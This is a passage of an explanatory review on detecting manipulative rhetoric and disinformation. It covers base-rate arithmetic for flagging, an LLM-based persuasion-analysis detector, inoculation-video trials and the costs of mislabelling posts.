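A *base rate* is how common something is before anyone tests for it. Suppose 200 of a platform's 10,000 political posts are disinformation, and a detector finds manipulative rhetoric in 80% of those 200 and 60% of the rest. These figures are assumed, but 60% is not unreasonably high, since at least one annotator marked loaded language in 61% of the FadeIT training posts.

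| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other posts | 5,880 | 3,920 | 9,800 |
| Total | 6,040 | 3,960 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 6,040 flagged posts (2.6%) are disinformation. A random post has a 2% chance of being disinformation, so a flag raises that chance by less than a percentage point. An unflagged post still has a 1% chance.

All 6,040 flagged posts in this example may really contain loaded language or a false dilemma. The flags are still a poor guide to disinformation because honest people write that way too.

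Other assumptions give similar results:

| Share of posts that are disinformation | Disinformation flagged | Other posts flagged | Flagged posts that are disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 60% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 92% | 72% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 80% | 23.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 60% | 0.13% |

The second row uses the rates from Modzelewski and colleagues, and the third uses the DIPROMATS rate for English tweets as the rate for honest posts. Maarouf and colleagues estimate that propaganda makes up well below 0.1% of social media content. The last row is closer to that estimate, although propaganda and disinformation are not the same.

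In the original example, half of the flags would be right only if the detector flagged just 160 of the 9,800 other posts, or 1.6%. Any common persuasion technique probably appears more often than that in honest political talk.

### Persuasion as a clue for disinformation detectors

Persuasion techniques can still help as one clue among several. The method that Modzelewski and colleagues developed has two steps:

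1. A language model receives definitions of the six groups and their techniques. It decides whether each group occurs in a text and explains why.
2. The model receives the text again with its own analysis, and decides whether the text is disinformation.

They compared this with three ordinary prompts on five collections, using 400 to 500 texts from each. The average F1 score rose from 0.711 to 0.815. The gain was larger for articles (0.715 to 0.842) than for social media posts (0.700 to 0.758), perhaps because a longer text gives the model more to analyse.

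The detailed categories account for only part of the gain. When the model received a general definition of persuasion without these categories, its average score was about 0.79, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement came from having the model analyse persuasion at all.

The method did much worse on texts in which the models found no persuasion, with an average F1 of 0.39 compared with 0.85 on the rest. Part of the gap arises because disinformation is rarer in those texts, which lowers F1. But lies in neutral prose are also hard to detect from their wording, and Modzelewski and colleagues say that fact-checking matters more for such texts.

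These scores would also be lower on a real platform, where disinformation makes up a smaller share of posts. About a third of the articles in the two newest collections are disinformation. If a third of the 10,000 posts in the earlier example were disinformation, 40% of the same detector's flags would be correct, instead of 2.6%. All five models date from 2024, so the results do not show how much the method would help the models people use now.

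*X-Troll* (2025) describes a system that analyses accounts instead of single posts. It learns to recognise techniques from the DIPROMATS labels, then uses them as one signal for finding state-sponsored accounts and names them when explaining its decisions. A whole posting history contains more evidence than one post, but 20 flagged posts from one account are not 20 independent pieces of evidence, because an honest campaigner with a blunt style writes that way every day. Investigators would still need other evidence, such as accounts that post the same text within seconds of one another.

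### Teaching people to recognise techniques

*Psychological inoculation* is training that warns people about a manipulation technique and shows them a harmless example before they encounter it in real content. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds each, including one on emotional language and one on false dilemmas.

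In six experiments with 6,464 participants, people watched either a training video or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented posts. Each post was either manipulative or a neutral version on the same subject. The table gives the results of the first five experiments as *Cohen's d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

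| Video | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| False dilemmas | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.68 means about 75% of viewers did better than the average person who hadn't seen the video. For a d of 0.22, the share is about 59%. The videos therefore improved people's ability to name a technique much more than their decisions about sharing. The smallest effects (0.10 and 0.11) could be due to chance.

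The experiments tested whether people can recognise manipulative rhetoric, the skill the videos taught. They tested resistance to disinformation only indirectly, because the manipulative posts were not necessarily false.

The researchers also showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within 24 hours, they asked some viewers and a similar group of non-viewers which technique a headline contained. One headline said that we must either improve education or deal with street crime. Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better than non-viewers by at most 4.5 percentage points. The effect was 0.09 on a scale for comparing proportions, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest worthwhile effect.

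### Trials from 2025 and 2026

The YouTube viewers knew from the question that they were looking for a technique, but people reading a social media feed have to remember the lesson unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, tested this with the emotional-language video. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed, watched a video partway through and then carried on scrolling.

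| Posts in the feed | Effect on sharing emotional or manipulative posts |
|---|---|
| Real tweets (two experiments) | No meaningful effect |
| Invented posts with several manipulation techniques | No meaningful effect |
| Only invented posts about emotional manipulation | Less sharing (d = 0.16) |

The results are evidence against the idea that a short video changes everyday behaviour. The experiments with real tweets are a less direct test, because software measured how emotional the tweets were, not whether they were manipulative. For example, a viewer who remembered the lesson might still have shared a moving post about an earthquake.

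A field trial on Twitter was inconclusive. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, aimed advertisements at lists of 967,640 users and found no meaningful change in what people posted. In the first of their two studies, 0.47% of the tweets with links led to unreliable sites, both in the group meant to see the training video and in the comparison group. But Twitter's privacy rules prevented the researchers from knowing who had seen a video, and they estimate that only about 7.5% of the targeted users had, so even a strong effect on those who saw one would have been hard to detect.

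*Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial. It tested training videos about scapegoating, taking information out of context and discrediting opponents. Google, which employs some of the researchers, helped to make the videos and showed them to more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. In the trial, three months after the vote, almost 20,000 people aged 45 or over watched either a training video or highlights of Lionel Messi's football career.

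The 50-second videos made people slightly better at rating manipulative posts as more manipulative than neutral ones (d = 0.08 to 0.12). Of the 20-second versions, only the one on discrediting had a clear effect on these ratings. People became a little more willing to share neutral posts, but in most cases no less willing to share manipulative ones. The longer scapegoating video made them slightly more willing to share posts that used scapegoating.

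The effects on naming techniques look larger, at up to 0.38, but the score is flawed because correct answers about neutral posts lower it. Biddlestone and colleagues say they took the percentage of manipulative posts for which someone named the right tactic and subtracted the percentage of neutral posts for which that person correctly chose "none of the above". Someone who answered everything correctly would therefore score 0 (100 − 100), while someone who saw scapegoating in every post would score 100 (100 − 0).

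After viewers watched the longer video on scapegoating, their share of correct answers rose by roughly 14 percentage points on scapegoating posts and fell by roughly 8 on neutral ones. They would therefore make fewer mistakes in a feed with equal numbers of each, but more mistakes if neutral posts outnumbered scapegoating ones by more than about 1.8 to 1, as they do in most feeds.

### Does the training make people distrust everything?

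Critics worry that people who learn to look for manipulation will start to see it everywhere. The European trial partly supports this concern, because viewers of all three videos named techniques in neutral posts more often. However, the viewers did not rate those posts as more manipulative, so they may have been trying out a new vocabulary without becoming more suspicious.

Researchers can use *signal detection theory* to measure how well people distinguish reliable from unreliable news, separately from how readily they call news unreliable. Someone who calls every headline unreliable catches all the unreliable ones but shows no skill at telling the two apart. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Inoculation games and videos improved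 people's ability to distinguish reliable from unreliable news and did not make them more suspicious overall.

*Re-examining the bad news game*, however, reports that Bad News, a game that teaches players about misinformation techniques, did not improve their ability to tell true Indian headlines from fake ones. One suggested reason is that the features it teaches also occur in real news, since reputable newspapers can be highly polarised. This is the same problem as with the fourth premise, but for human readers.

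*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, accepts that training may slightly lower trust in some ambiguous real news. However, it suggests that study design could produce some of the apparent scepticism.

People may not need to be much more suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, which combines studies of 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people rated true news as much more accurate than false news (d = 1.12). They were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. If people can spot false news when asked, they may share it because they lack the motivation to consider its accuracy, and a lesson on false dilemmas would not change that.

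Overall, the training helps people recognise techniques when someone asks them to. The evidence that it changes what they share is much weaker. Courses should include plenty of sound arguments and ordinary news, so that students also practise leaving posts unlabelled.

### Explaining a flag to readers

A platform could also show readers a label next to the post. IPIE's *Platform Responses to Misinformation* (2023) combined 43 studies of content labels and corrections, but these concern misinformation. Their results may not apply to labels for loaded language, because loaded language, unlike falsehood, does not give readers a reason to reject a claim.

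Asking readers a question about a claim might be more useful than telling them it is a fallacy. Kronhardt and Gerken (2026), in *Systemic Digital Exploitation and Counteractive Persuasive Technologies*, describe FallacyCheck, a tool they built to prompt readers with Socratic questions. Their paper is theoretical and presents no new data on whether such tools work. For the invented post about the mayor, such a tool could highlight "she wants to take our cars away" and ask, "Did the mayor propose this?" A reader could then check the proposal, and would lose little if the question was misplaced.

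The same highlight could save a fact-checker time by picking out a checkable claim, about what the mayor said, from a post that is otherwise mostly opinion. The fact-checker would still have to decide whether the claim is false and important enough to correct.

Who gives the explanation also matters. *Inoculation hesitancy* reports that more people were willing to watch a training video from Harvard than from Meta, which owns Facebook. People might ignore an explanation from a platform they distrust, although the study did not test labels on posts.

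### What a wrong label costs

A fallacy label can misdescribe a post's rhetoric, and even an accurate label can lead someone to treat an honest post as disinformation. How much harm either mistake does depends on how people use the label.

| Use | What happens to an honest post | How someone could put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nobody can read it | The author appeals, perhaps after the vote |
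| Lower ranking | Fewer people see it | The author appeals, if she learns what happened |
| Warning | Readers may distrust it | Readers can still judge the post for themselves |
| Explanation | Readers see a weak criticism of it | Readers can check the reason |
| Research | It distorts a statistic | Researchers check a sample and correct the total |

**Removal.** In the base-rate example, a platform that removed every flagged post would delete 160 pieces of disinformation and 5,880 other posts, and would leave 40 pieces of disinformation online. Much of the deleted material would be ordinary political speech. The European Court of Human Rights has held since 1976 that free expression protects ideas that offend, shock or disturb. Its rulings bind governments, not platforms, but a law that forced platforms to delete loaded language would be hard to reconcile with those rulings.

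The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, while taking account of free expression. It does not make disinformation illegal in itself. A platform that removes or demotes a post must generally give the author its reasons and a way to complain. "Your post contains a false dilemma" would be a poor reason unless the platform's rules banned false dilemmas, and most politicians would find such a rule too hard to follow.

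Even lowering a post's rank can affect a whole party. Macagno found fallacies in 87.1% of Matteo Salvini's argumentative tweets and 18.9% of Joe Biden's. If two rivals in the same election differed that much, and a platform hid every fallacious argument, voters would see about 13 of every 100 arguments from one and 81 from the other. This could happen even if every label were correct and neither candidate had spread disinformation.

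Detectors can also introduce unfairness. Three of the DIPROMATS teams gave their systems the author's country as an extra input. This may help a detector match the annotators' labels, but the detector could then flag a sentence from a Chinese embassy and pass the same sentence from an American one. A platform that used a fallacy detector for ranking would need to exclude such inputs and publish how often it demotes each party's posts.

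**Warnings and explanations** leave the post online, so readers can disagree with the label. A bare warning is riskier than an explanation because many people would take "contains manipulative rhetoric" to mean "false". In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace professional fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users, similar to those on X. Such notes could explain a strawman by quoting what the opponent really said, which readers can check without knowing the names of fallacies.

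Mistakes do the least harm in research, provided that researchers measure them. Suppose a detector flags strawmen in 1,000 of a party's posts, and annotators check a random 100 of them and reject 30. The researcher can estimate that about 700 of the flags are correct, then check a sample of unflagged posts for strawmen the detector missed. She should do this separately for each party, because 70% of the flags may be correct for one party and only 50% for another.
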